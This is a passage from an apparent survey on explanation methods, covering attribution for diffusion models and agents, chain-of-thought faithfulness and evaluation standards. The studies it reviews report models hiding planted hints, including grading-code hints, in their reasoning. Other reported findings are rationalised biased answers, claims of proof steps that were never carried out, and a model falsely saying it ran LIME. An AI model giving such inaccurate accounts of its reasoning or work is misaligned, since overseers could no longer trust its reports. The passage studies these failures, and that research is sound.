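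Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, write that no earlier method had put these settings into practice. Their method, DLIG, applies Integrated Gradients to the hidden states of one layer at one denoising step:

$$(a-a')\odot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F_t}{\partial a}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $a$ is the set of hidden states with the prompt present, $a'$ is the same set with the prompt masked, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. By default, $F_t$ measures the probability the model assigns to the words it has written by step $t$. Those words stay in place whether or not the prompt is masked. Repeating the calculation across layers and steps shows where and when the prompt has an effect.

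They used it to test hypotheses about DiffuGPT-M, a model with 355 million parameters. When asked whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the model answered "Yes" too often. It was right for 90.8 percent of the pairs with the same meaning but only 36.4 percent of the others. One possible reason was that "Yes" and "No" use evidence from different depths of the network, but the attribution for both centred just above layer 7 of 24. In logic puzzles, the attribution concentrated on the correct chain of facts about as strongly when the model was wrong as when it was right. This counts against the idea that relying on irrelevant facts caused its errors.

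Such negative findings are reliable only if the method can detect a difference. DLIG scores words that are already visible to the model, which may be able to predict them without the prompt, so the method could understate the prompt's role. In the deeper layers, the hidden state at one word's position may also contain information from other words, as Jain and Wallace found with the BiLSTM. Aswal and Hudelot recommend DLIG as a first check that takes less compute than experiments that intervene on the model.

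Masked diffusion makes it easier to choose a baseline for Integrated Gradients. Madsen and colleagues use the embedding of the mask token, which the model was trained on. They describe the whole path from the mask embedding to the word embedding as within the training distribution too, but ordinary masked training covers only the two endpoints.

Image diffusion models start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a text prompt. *What the DAAM* (2022) added up attention scores over all layers and steps of Stable Diffusion to show which parts of a picture each word influenced. The total doesn't show when a word had its influence. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (2024) found that the overall shape forms before the details, and that the prompt conveys its information in the early stage. An explanation of a late step would therefore attribute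 little to the prompt. Treating it as an explanation of the whole picture would be much the same mistake as with the invented fact in the summary.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to read the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium at steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28 and answer questions about the finished picture. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6, but its answers about textures, clothing and colours improved a lot. This suggests that the image model settles those details later, though a wrong answer at step 6 could also mean that the language model failed to read information that was already present.

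They also ranked 1,375 components of the image model by their contribution to attributes such as the colour of a door. To test the ranking, they replaced the top components' outputs with those from a run on a different prompt, such as one with a blue door instead of a red one. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random components. Swapping 32 changed it in 86 percent, compared with 13 percent for random ones. This is good evidence that the components matter, because the experiment changed the model and observed the result. But the components were ranked at step 6 and swapped at every step, so the test doesn't show at which steps they matter. All these results come from one image model, and the pictures were judged by another language model whose judgments weren't checked against human ones.

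Denoising an image doesn't require choosing discrete tokens, so a gradient can in principle pass through all the steps. Yamamoto and colleagues point out that such a long path can make gradients unstable. They avoid this problem by reading the activations directly at the step of interest.

### Agents that act on their own output

An agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as calling a booking system and reading its replies. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports that attributions were stable on a static task but could not locate failures in agent runs.

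The static task was to sort job advertisements into IT and other jobs. The stability figure in the paper's abstract, a rank correlation of 0.86 under small changes, comes from a logistic regression on weighted word counts. The figure for a small neural network was 0.61. Linear models naturally give stable explanations, so the static half of the comparison uses an easy case.

The agents attempted 50 airline customer-service tasks using o4-mini and 33 web tasks using GPT-4.1. GPT-5 read the log of each run and marked violations of six rules, such as choosing suitable tools and keeping track of the current state. On the airline tasks, it marked failures to keep track of the state in 53 percent of failed runs and 19 percent of successful ones. These percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but another table in the paper lists 22 failures and 28 successes. Only two of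 the web tasks succeeded, which is too few for a comparison.

Chaduvula and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict success on the airline tasks from GPT-5's six yes-or-no marks, then computed SHAP values for that regression. The most important marks were those for following the user's intent, keeping track of the state and using tools correctly. The SHAP values couldn't show where a run had gone wrong, but no method could have done so from these marks, because they don't record when anything happened. SHAP also explained the small regression and not the agent's language model, so the study doesn't show that attribution fails on agents.

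GPT-5's marks show what kind of mistake occurred in a particular run, which is more useful for debugging. But they are one model's judgments about a log, and Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that the marks mainly support conclusions about correlation.

A direct test would be to take a run in which the agent cancelled the wrong booking and attribute the probability of that cancellation to the earlier messages and tool results. Deleting an early search result while keeping the later steps that relied on it would create a history that could never have happened. Deleting it and rerunning the agent from that point would keep the history consistent, but the new run might never reach the cancellation. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by planting a known error in a tool result and checking whether the attribution finds it, as the ContextCite experiments did with hidden instructions.

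### New problems and older ambiguities

The choice of score, the choice of what to hold fixed and the jumps between experts could all arise in a classifier too. For example, a loan applicant who saw conflicting explanations from LIME and SHAP already had to ask what each one explained. Generating text makes these ambiguities worse because each answer involves many predictions, and the analyst has to make the choices for all of them.

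The self-attribution fallacy is new in the sense used here because it requires a model that reads its own output as input. The same is true of the influence that passes through a word the model has picked, and of the impossible history created by deleting one step of an agent's run. None of this began with chatbots, since the translation model that Pruthi and colleagues manipulated in 2019 also wrote word by word and read its own output.

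It is less clear how much harm the new problems cause. Nguyen measured how much credit the model's own words receive, but not how often people misread the maps. A user study could show people next-token and prompt-only maps of the same invented fact, without saying which type each map is, and ask them where the error came from.

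## Explanations written by the model itself

A language model can explain itself before or after it answers. An explanation given afterwards comes too late to affect the answer. A chain of thought comes first and becomes part of the model's input as it produces the answer, so changing the chain of thought can change the answer. Evidence that explanations given afterwards are unfaithful therefore doesn't automatically count against chains of thought, although researchers often treat the two as one subject.

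### Classifiers that wrote reasons

Before chatbots, researchers trained classifiers on human-written explanations so that the models would justify each label in a sentence. Camburu and colleagues (2020), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, studied a model that judged whether one sentence follows from another. They searched for inputs that made it contradict itself and found many pairs of explanations that couldn't both be true, like "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in the image" for the same picture. Such a contradiction reveals a fault, but the fault may be in the decision or only in the wording of the explanation.

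Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2021), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, tested whether a model's labels and explanations come from related processes inside the model, which is necessary for the explanations to be faithful. They checked whether both were disturbed at about the same level of input noise, and whether both depended on the same input words. Models based on T5, a text-generating Transformer, passed both tests. But an explanation can depend on the same words as the label and still give the wrong reason for it.

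### Biased prompts and damaged reasoning

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on prompts with planted biases. In one version, the correct option in every worked example was in the same position. The models often picked the option in that position for the new question, and their chains of thought argued for it without mentioning the pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2025) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, but elsewhere gives the same figure as the share of cases in which the answer changed.

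Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, altered the reasoning instead of the question. They cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, and then had Claude models answer. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, it didn't depend on that half. The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

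However, an unchanged answer is hard to interpret. A model that has written "144 = 12 × 12" on the way to a square root may still answer 12 when someone deletes that step, because it has also memorized the answer. The deleted step may have been one of two routes to the answer, like "dull" in the review that also contained "clumsy", or it may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

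Developers train reasoning models, usually with reinforcement learning, to write long chains of thought. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They added hints to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. Some hints were social, such as a suggested answer, and others were hidden in metadata or in what looked like code for grading the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 percent.

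*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs, or about 29 percent. In those cases, the share of chains of thought that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted this share better than parameter count did, so the results give little support to the idea that size itself makes chains of thought less faithful.

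The models mentioned hints that appealed to consistency least often (35.5 percent), followed by suggested answers (53.9 percent). Both are human-sounding cues, which might seem the easiest to mention. Young had expected the lowest rates for metadata and grading code.

The percentages depend a good deal on the grader. In an earlier analysis of the same 10,276 cases, Young found that three automatic graders gave overall rates up to 12.9 points apart, and on suggested answers two of them agreed hardly more often than chance. Grading is difficult because a chain of thought can mention a hint without treating it as a reason. For example, "The user suggests B, but let me check" may precede an honest check or a rationalization.

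A simple keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young concludes that models recognize the hint's influence and systematically suppress it. That conclusion is too strong, because final answers are usually short summaries that omit most of the reasoning. The gap still matters to users of products that show only the final answer.

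Reasoning models seem to acknowledge hints more often than ordinary models. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found a significant difference across several types of cue. Barez and colleagues report rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which isn't a reasoning model. But R1 scored 39 percent in Anthropic's test, so a model has no single rate of faithfulness. R1's rate varied even more in a study of 445 logic puzzles, cited by Young, in which it mentioned harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent.

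### Contradictory answers without planted hints

All these tests plant something in the prompt, which ordinary users rarely do. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unfaithful reasoning on questions with nothing planted in them. They asked models yes-or-no questions comparing two things, such as whether one film was released before another, then swapped the two things and asked again. The correct answer is "Yes" to one version and "No" to the other, so a model that answers "No" to both must be wrong once, and its reasoning may show how it reached the wrong answer.

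In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to judge whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and answered "No" in 198 of 200 runs. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it answered "No" in 126 of 200 runs, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument looks acceptable alone, but together they suggest that the model already favored "No" before it produced either argument.

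The dataset contained 4,834 such pairs, and each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points, the model leaned towards "Yes" or "No" by at least 5 points on that whole group of questions, and its errors went in the direction of that leaning. The highest rates were 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.42 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. The rates were 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1, 0.14 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget.

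The lowest figures are too small to interpret. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2 percent of the pairs are still ambiguous despite their filters, and stricter filtering had already lowered the range from 3.2–19.6 percent in earlier versions of the paper. Ambiguous questions might explain all of a 0.3 percent rate, but not all of GPT-4o-mini's 13 percent.

The wording may merely change which facts a model recalls. In the median model, 52 percent of the unfaithful pairs involved inconsistent facts alone, such as two release dates for the same film, and 18 percent involved a change of argument with the same facts. Different recall could explain many of the inconsistent dates but not the changes of argument. However, the errors in the dates consistently favoured one answer.

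Even when a bias determines which date the model writes, the written reasoning may still affect the answer. The model may write a wrong year because it is biased towards "No", and then conclude "No" from that year. Its chain of thought would describe the last step accurately but leave out why the year was wrong.

The same researchers examined solutions to 215 problems from the Putnam mathematics competition, keeping only those with correct final answers. One problem asks for which $n$ there are positive integers with $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, tried one example for $n=2$, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n\ge2$, without showing any such examination. In a separate chat, the same model classified the step as clearly invalid. When the researchers regenerated solutions to problems with a confirmed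 shortcut of this kind, 65 percent contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8 percent, so the shortcuts weren't random mistakes. In all three pairs of models they compared, the reasoning model took fewer shortcuts.

### Comparing stated reasons with measured causes

A hint test checks one planted cause, while Matton compares all the main elements of a question with the reasons the model gives. In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job. It preferred the woman in 74 percent of 100 trials. When the genders were swapped and nothing else changed, it still preferred the woman in 70 percent. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

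To measure this systematically, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The causal effect of concept $C$ is the average change in the distribution of answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal C'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the answer, $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the concept's value $c$ replaced by $c'$, $\mathcal C'$ is the set of alternative values, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The method then records how often the model's explanations present each concept as a reason. Faithfulness is the correlation between these two lists of numbers, where 1 is the best score.

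| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The oldest model scored best on both, but each column is based on 30 questions and the uncertainty intervals overlap widely (0.42 to 1.00 for the highest score). Individual questions are more informative than the scores. One describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale and asks which is "generally incompetent". GPT-4o nearly always declined to choose, citing the ambiguity of the story. When the rewritten question left out the men's incomes, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of income had evidently contributed to its refusal, probably through safety training, but GPT-4o never acknowledged this in its explanations.

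A high correlation can also hide a serious omission. GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on the same question because its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which did have the largest effect. They almost never mentioned income, though its effect was three quarters as large.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) compared self-explanations directly with older explanation methods. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two camera listings, describe the same thing. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B score the importance of each part of the records and propose a change that would reverse the decision. With the basic prompt, the models gave their decision before the scores, so the scores couldn't have influenced it.

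To test the scores, they removed the highest-scoring parts step by step and measured the area under the accuracy curve. A smaller area is better, because accuracy should fall quickly when the parts that mattered are removed. When the models scored whole fields, such as a camera's name, their own scores gave areas of 0.15 to 0.32, while the post-hoc methods, including a relative of LIME, stayed below 0.1. The changes the models proposed reversed the decision in 63 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 82 to 100 percent for the post-hoc methods.

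This comparison favours the post-hoc methods, which find their answers by altering records and watching the output. One of them, CERTA, reversed the decision every time, as expected of a method that keeps altering a record until the decision flips. Still, about a fifth to a third of the edits proposed in the self-explanations failed to reverse the decision, which any user could discover by trying them. A model with that error rate doesn't predict its own behaviour well.

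Teofili and colleagues also asked each model 20 times how it had computed its scores. None of the models had run a formal attribution method, but ChatGPT-5 claimed in most replies to have run LIME and gave the formulas, though some replies called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said it had not run the algorithm. Llama's accounts changed from one record to the next.

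The self-explanations still had some value. Teofili and colleagues combined the top-scoring features from three prompts and used a post-hoc method to test only those. The results were nearly as good as those of a full search and took up to ten times less computation. The models must have scored many of the right features highly, although common sense about which fields identify a product might have led to the same features.

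### Necessary, sufficient or neither

Barez and colleagues conclude from the evidence up to 2025 that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. They worry about how people use chains of thought, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving them present them as a way to interpret the model. Of the 27 papers on autonomous systems, 17 did so.

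They argue against sufficiency on the grounds that many components of a Transformer work in parallel, and several routes can lead to the same answer. A chain of thought is one sequence of sentences, so at best it reports part of what happened. They also describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then, without comment, uses the correct value of 13 to find the perimeter. Someone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

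Another of their examples is an explanation given after the fact. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate of the sum with features that work like a lookup table. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. This is strong evidence about explanations requested afterward, because researchers had traced the computation inside the model. It isn't evidence about reasoning that a model writes out and then uses to reach an answer.

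The claim that a chain of thought isn't necessary is easier to accept, because researchers can intervene on a model's activations whether or not it has written any reasoning. Barez and colleagues recommend using such experiments to check the written reasoning.

Their definition of faithfulness is stricter than the usual one because it requires the reasoning to be sound as well as to reflect the model's decision process. LIME's explanation of the newsgroup classifier would not meet that definition, because the reasons it revealed were bad. But an accurate explanation of bad reasoning is still faithful in the sense that matters for finding a model's faults.

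*Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) argues that a model's explanation of its own output does not explain the mechanism behind that output at all. When a user asks for an explanation, the model runs again and predicts likely words, as it does for any request. The resulting text does not report the model's weights, activations or training data. Sarkar therefore calls it an "exoplanation", because it stands outside the output it is about. LIME, SHAP and saliency maps, by contrast, have a concrete relation to the model's behaviour. He cites the New York lawyers who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had made up were real, and ChatGPT said they were.

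Sarkar is right that an explanation has no special authority just because the model that gave the answer wrote it, and the entity-resolution results support him. But he calls it "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect the process behind the answer if the model can't access information about that process, and this condition doesn't quite hold. When a Transformer explains an answer in the same conversation, it attends to hidden states at the positions of the question and answer, which took part in producing that answer. Whether models use those states to report accurately has to be tested, and the results so far are mostly discouraging.

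Written explanations are also more like LIME than they seem, since LIME doesn't examine weights or activations either. LIME's explanations are tied to the model by testing predictions against the model's outputs, and researchers can test a written explanation in the same way, as Matton did. Sarkar's argument is weakest for chains of thought, because he treats the order of answer and explanation as unimportant, but reasoning that comes before the answer helps produce it.

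Sarkar would keep these texts. People rarely explain their own behaviour in terms of neurons, and an argument for or against an answer can help a user judge it. He proposes that chatbots introduce such arguments with a warning that they don't describe how the answer came about.

### Unfaithful or incomplete

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues against the pessimistic reading of hint tests. Any short text leaves out most of what a large network computes, so a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete but still reflect the model's reasoning in what it does include. The paper doesn't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, only that omitting the hint doesn't prove a chain unfaithful.

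They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The hints were a Stanford professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking an option. By the hint test, at least 80 percent of the chains were unfaithful in every setting. They then applied other tests to these supposedly unfaithful chains.

One test replaces the model's whole chain of reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain mattered. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many settings, and in 60 percent for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. Another test, FUR, retrains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time. It counts a chain as faithful if forgetting any step changes the answer the model gives without a chain. At least half of the chains that could be tested on Llama-3.2-3B passed.

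The results of these tests don't corroborate each other. FUR applies only when the model gives the same answer with and without the chain. A chain passes the dots test only when replacing it with dots changes the answer, so a chain that qualifies for FUR will usually fail the dots test. FUR is also easy to pass, since one influential step is enough.

Zaman and Srivastava next asked whether models would mention the hint if given more room. They sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ chains mentions it:

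$$\text{faithful@}k=\mathbb E\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples for a question that switched to the hinted answer, and $c$ is how many of those mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma-3-4B reached about 0.9 at $k=16$, and the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was metadata or black squares, the curves hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that much apparent unfaithfulness comes from tight limits on length.

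The measure doesn't support that conclusion, because it adds more chains, not longer ones. It also rises with $k$ whenever some chains mention the hint. If each chain did so independently with a probability of only 13 percent, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would already be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx0.89$$

A user who reads one chain would still miss the hint 87 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava answer that random mentions would produce similar curves for all three hints. But random mentions would also produce a nearly flat curve for a hint that almost no chain mentions. If each chain has a 0.1 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 does is under 2 percent. Anthropic's hint study also found that unfaithful chains were longer than faithful ones, which doesn't fit the idea that chains leave out hints for lack of space.

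Their best evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ the chains written for each, and $p_h$ the probability of the hinted answer. The two effects are

$$\text{direct}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x_h,c)-p_h(x,c)\big]\qquad \text{indirect}=\mathbb E\big[p_h(x,c_h)-p_h(x,c)\big]$$

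Suppose the hinted answer normally has a probability of 0.1. If the hint is added to the prompt but the chain is the one written without it, the probability rises to 0.3, so the direct effect is 0.2. If the prompt has no hint but the chain is the one written with it, the probability rises to 0.5, so the indirect effect is 0.4. In the experiments, chains that never mentioned the professor had an indirect effect clearly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata, and the indirect effect for black squares.

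So the hint influenced the text of these chains, which in turn influenced the answer. Some of this effect may be trivial, since at least some of the chains state an answer that the model can simply copy. An indirect effect also doesn't make a chain faithful. A chain could make a one-sided case for the professor's answer and lead the model to that answer without ever mentioning the professor. It would score high on this measure but mislead a reader about why it argued for that answer.

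The hint test was unreliable in this study because it used a language model to judge whether a chain mentioned the hint. Only 36 percent of the mentions the judge reported were real, and it missed 69 percent of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the dots test and FUR on chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held. A smaller set of experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model Qwen-3-32B gave broadly similar results, except that Qwen's chains made the hinted answer less likely with metadata hints.

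Zaman and Srivastava disagree with Barez and colleagues less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues accept that a chain can be useful without matching the computation one to one, and Zaman and Srivastava accept that hint tests measure something worth knowing. They differ on how much an omission matters. In a hint test, the omitted item matters more than most details because the answer would have been different without it. A user who asks why the model chose B would want to know about it, so for that user the chain has failed, even if every sentence in it describes a step the model took.

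Training can make models more likely to mention what influenced their answers. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2025 method that teaches models to admit when they exploit a flaw in a task. It reduced undetected cases from 88 to 6 percent. Zaman and Srivastava object that the method's test cases closely resembled its training data. They fear that developers will train models to mention planted hints instead of revealing what influences them in ordinary use.

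### Text and heat maps

Written explanations inherit a weakness from saliency maps. They can convince people by resembling what a good reason is expected to look like, as a saliency map that outlined a bird did, but nothing in how they are produced guarantees a link to the model's computation. Randomizing the model's weights and checking whether the explanation changed exposed this weakness in saliency maps. That test doesn't help with written explanations, because a language model with random weights writes gibberish, so the explanation changes whether or not the original reflected the computation.

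Written explanations can fail in ways that heat maps do not. A fluent explanation can omit the decisive factor without leaving a visible gap, and it can describe work that never took place, such as a careful examination or a run of LIME. A heat map only gives every pixel a score, although the scores may be misleading. These failures are new relative to ordinary classifiers, which do not write text, but the rationale-writing classifiers of 2020 already had them.

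When a model explains itself, the explainer has the same faults as the system being explained. Attention weights are a precedent because they are also part of the model, and Pruthi and colleagues trained them to hide a classifier's use of gender. But unlike computing a heat map, asking a model for its reasons changes the prompt, which may change the answer the reasons were meant to explain.

A chain of thought can be part of the computation that produces a model's answer, whereas deleting a saliency map doesn't change the classifier's decision. This makes a new failure possible, in which the chain of thought influences the answer without revealing what influenced the chain itself. It also makes chains of thought easier to test than saliency maps in one respect, because researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

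## Whether methods got worse or standards got stricter

People who say that explanation methods broke down assume that the methods used to work. That impression came from the checks researchers ran at the time, and for some years the usual check was to look at the result. The methods may be no better or worse than before. The later failures may have appeared because researchers raised their standards, or because people started using explanations to settle bigger questions, such as whether a chatbot is safe to release.

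### From pictures to definitions

The 2017 paper introducing SmoothGrad compared saliency maps by eye. It stated that there was "no ground truth to allow for quantitative evaluation" and that it was following earlier work. Chaszczewicz, who quotes the paper, describes this as normal for saliency methods of that period. But as Nauta, Trienes and colleagues point out in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), looking at a strange map doesn't reveal whether the network or the method is at fault.

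Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the word. He found that researchers wanted several different things from explanations, including trust, clues about causes and fair decisions. In one of his examples, a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. An explanation that asthma lowered the predicted risk would be faithful to the model and useful to someone checking it, but dangerous if a hospital took it as medical knowledge. Lipton therefore wanted anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and give evidence that the explanation meets it.

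He also warned that moving a single pixel might produce a very different saliency map, a year before Ghorbani and colleagues demonstrated something similar. The main criticisms of these methods therefore appeared soon after the methods themselves.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, described the prevailing standard as "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three levels of testing:

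- In *application-grounded* tests, experts do their real work with the explanations, as when doctors make diagnoses.
- In *human-grounded* tests, ordinary people do a simpler task, such as predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation.
- In *functionally grounded* tests, a formal measure takes the place of people.

They thought formal measures were most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model or explanation in question. Deletion scores and ROAR are formal measures. Researchers often skipped those experiments with people.

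### Useful or faithful

An explanation can pass a test of usefulness even if it contains no information about how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented heat map that highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the answers with sensible-looking maps and reject the others, so they make better decisions with the maps than without them. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore advise researchers to keep human judgments of an explanation's quality out of tests of faithfulness.

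They also trace existing faithfulness tests to three assumptions. The first is that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way, so different explanations of them can't both be faithful. The second is that a model reasons similarly about similar inputs that get similar outputs, which is why researchers shift an image slightly and expect the same map. The third, which deletion tests rely on, is that each part of the input contributes independently.

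Jacovi and Goldberg list these assumptions without defending them, and all three can be false. Two networks can compute exclusive-or through different intermediate steps, and in the phrase "never fails", the effect of one word depends on the other. When a method fails one of these tests, the assumption may be wrong rather than the method.

Jacovi and Goldberg also explain why failures were bound to accumulate. An explanation leaves out part of what the model computes, so the two will always diverge on some inputs. Someone who needs only one counterexample to call a method unfaithful can eventually find one. Jacovi and Goldberg observed that critics mostly argued this way, and they expected the negative results to continue. Explanations of large language models were therefore certain to fail this all-or-nothing standard, and their failure is weak evidence of a problem specific to language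 models.

### Finding a fault that nobody suspects

Explanations can also be judged by whether they help someone find a defect. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that an image classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Although snow is easy to see and suspect, demonstrations like this made explanations seem good at catching shortcuts. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't know about.

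They built classifiers with known defects. For a task that estimates bone age from X-rays of hands, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training images of children who had not reached puberty, so the network learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group. The other planted shortcuts were a striped pattern and a blurred background, and the other datasets were X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs. To confirm that a network relied on a shortcut, they took images that it had not assigned to the class $j$ linked with the shortcut, added the signal and measured how often the prediction changed to $j$:

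$$\text{spurious score}=\Pr\big(\hat y(x\text{ with signal})=j\;\big|\;\hat y(x)\ne j\big)$$

If 180 of 200 such X-rays changed to the pre-puberty class, the score would be 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues counted a network as defective if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and signal.

The experimenters tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop. The maps revealed the tag and the stripes when the experimenters knew what to look for and used images that contained the signal, but the maps were less effective for the blur. On images without the signal, the maps from defective and normal networks were too similar to reveal the defect reliably. The maps also tended to suggest that a normal network relied on a signal it didn't use.

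In a separate experiment, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model. They saw SmoothGrad maps, influential training images, scores for concepts such as stripes, or only the predictions. No type of explanation helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among people who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only when the shortcut signal was visible. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) claims that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts.

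Only the false alarms in the 2022 study are clear evidence that the maps were unfaithful. Even a perfectly faithful map could fail to reveal the model's defect when the X-ray has no tag to highlight. The study's other results show that explaining individual predictions is a poor way to search a model for defects nobody has thought of.

### How often researchers checked

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020. A third of the papers offered only selected examples as evidence, about 58 percent included a quantitative test, and 22 percent included a study with people. Fewer than a quarter of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 5 percent of all the papers.

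Evaluation practice improved over the period. The share of papers with quantitative tests rose slightly and the share with only examples fell, while the share with user studies stayed around 20 percent. An earlier review of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 found that only 21 percent contained any evaluation beyond toy examples, though the two reviews selected their papers differently.

However, a quantitative test may measure whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. Nauta and colleagues list more than 60 papers that compared explanations with what domain knowledge would lead one to expect. On that test, a map that correctly marked the hospital tag would score badly. They list only five papers that randomized the model's weights, though papers from before 2018 could hardly have done so, because randomization tests were new that year.

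More recent counts don't show a clear improvement. Moshkovitz and colleagues report that 56 percent of the 617 papers they surveyed from 2023 and 2024 claimed to test faithfulness, and 11 percent included user studies. The fall in user studies from 22 to 11 percent is not a reliable trend, because this survey covered fewer conferences and used a language model to read the papers. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) puts the share with user studies at 0.7 percent for the last decade. It tried to cover the whole literature on explainable AI, which probably explains much of the difference.

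In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of people who used these methods, 44 percent of the respondents said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. They had chosen their methods more often for ease of implementation (53 percent) or popularity (47 percent) than for support from rigorous research (29 percent).

Checks on explanations can disagree, so a method that passes one can fail another. A counterfactual explanation tells a user what would have to change for the model to decide differently. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) found that the standard scores for such explanations generally correlate only weakly with people's ratings. In a user study reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), explanations that people could act on improved their performance, but responses to the final questionnaire did not differ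 significantly between these explanations, placebo explanations and no explanation. The standards have therefore become more numerous as well as stricter.

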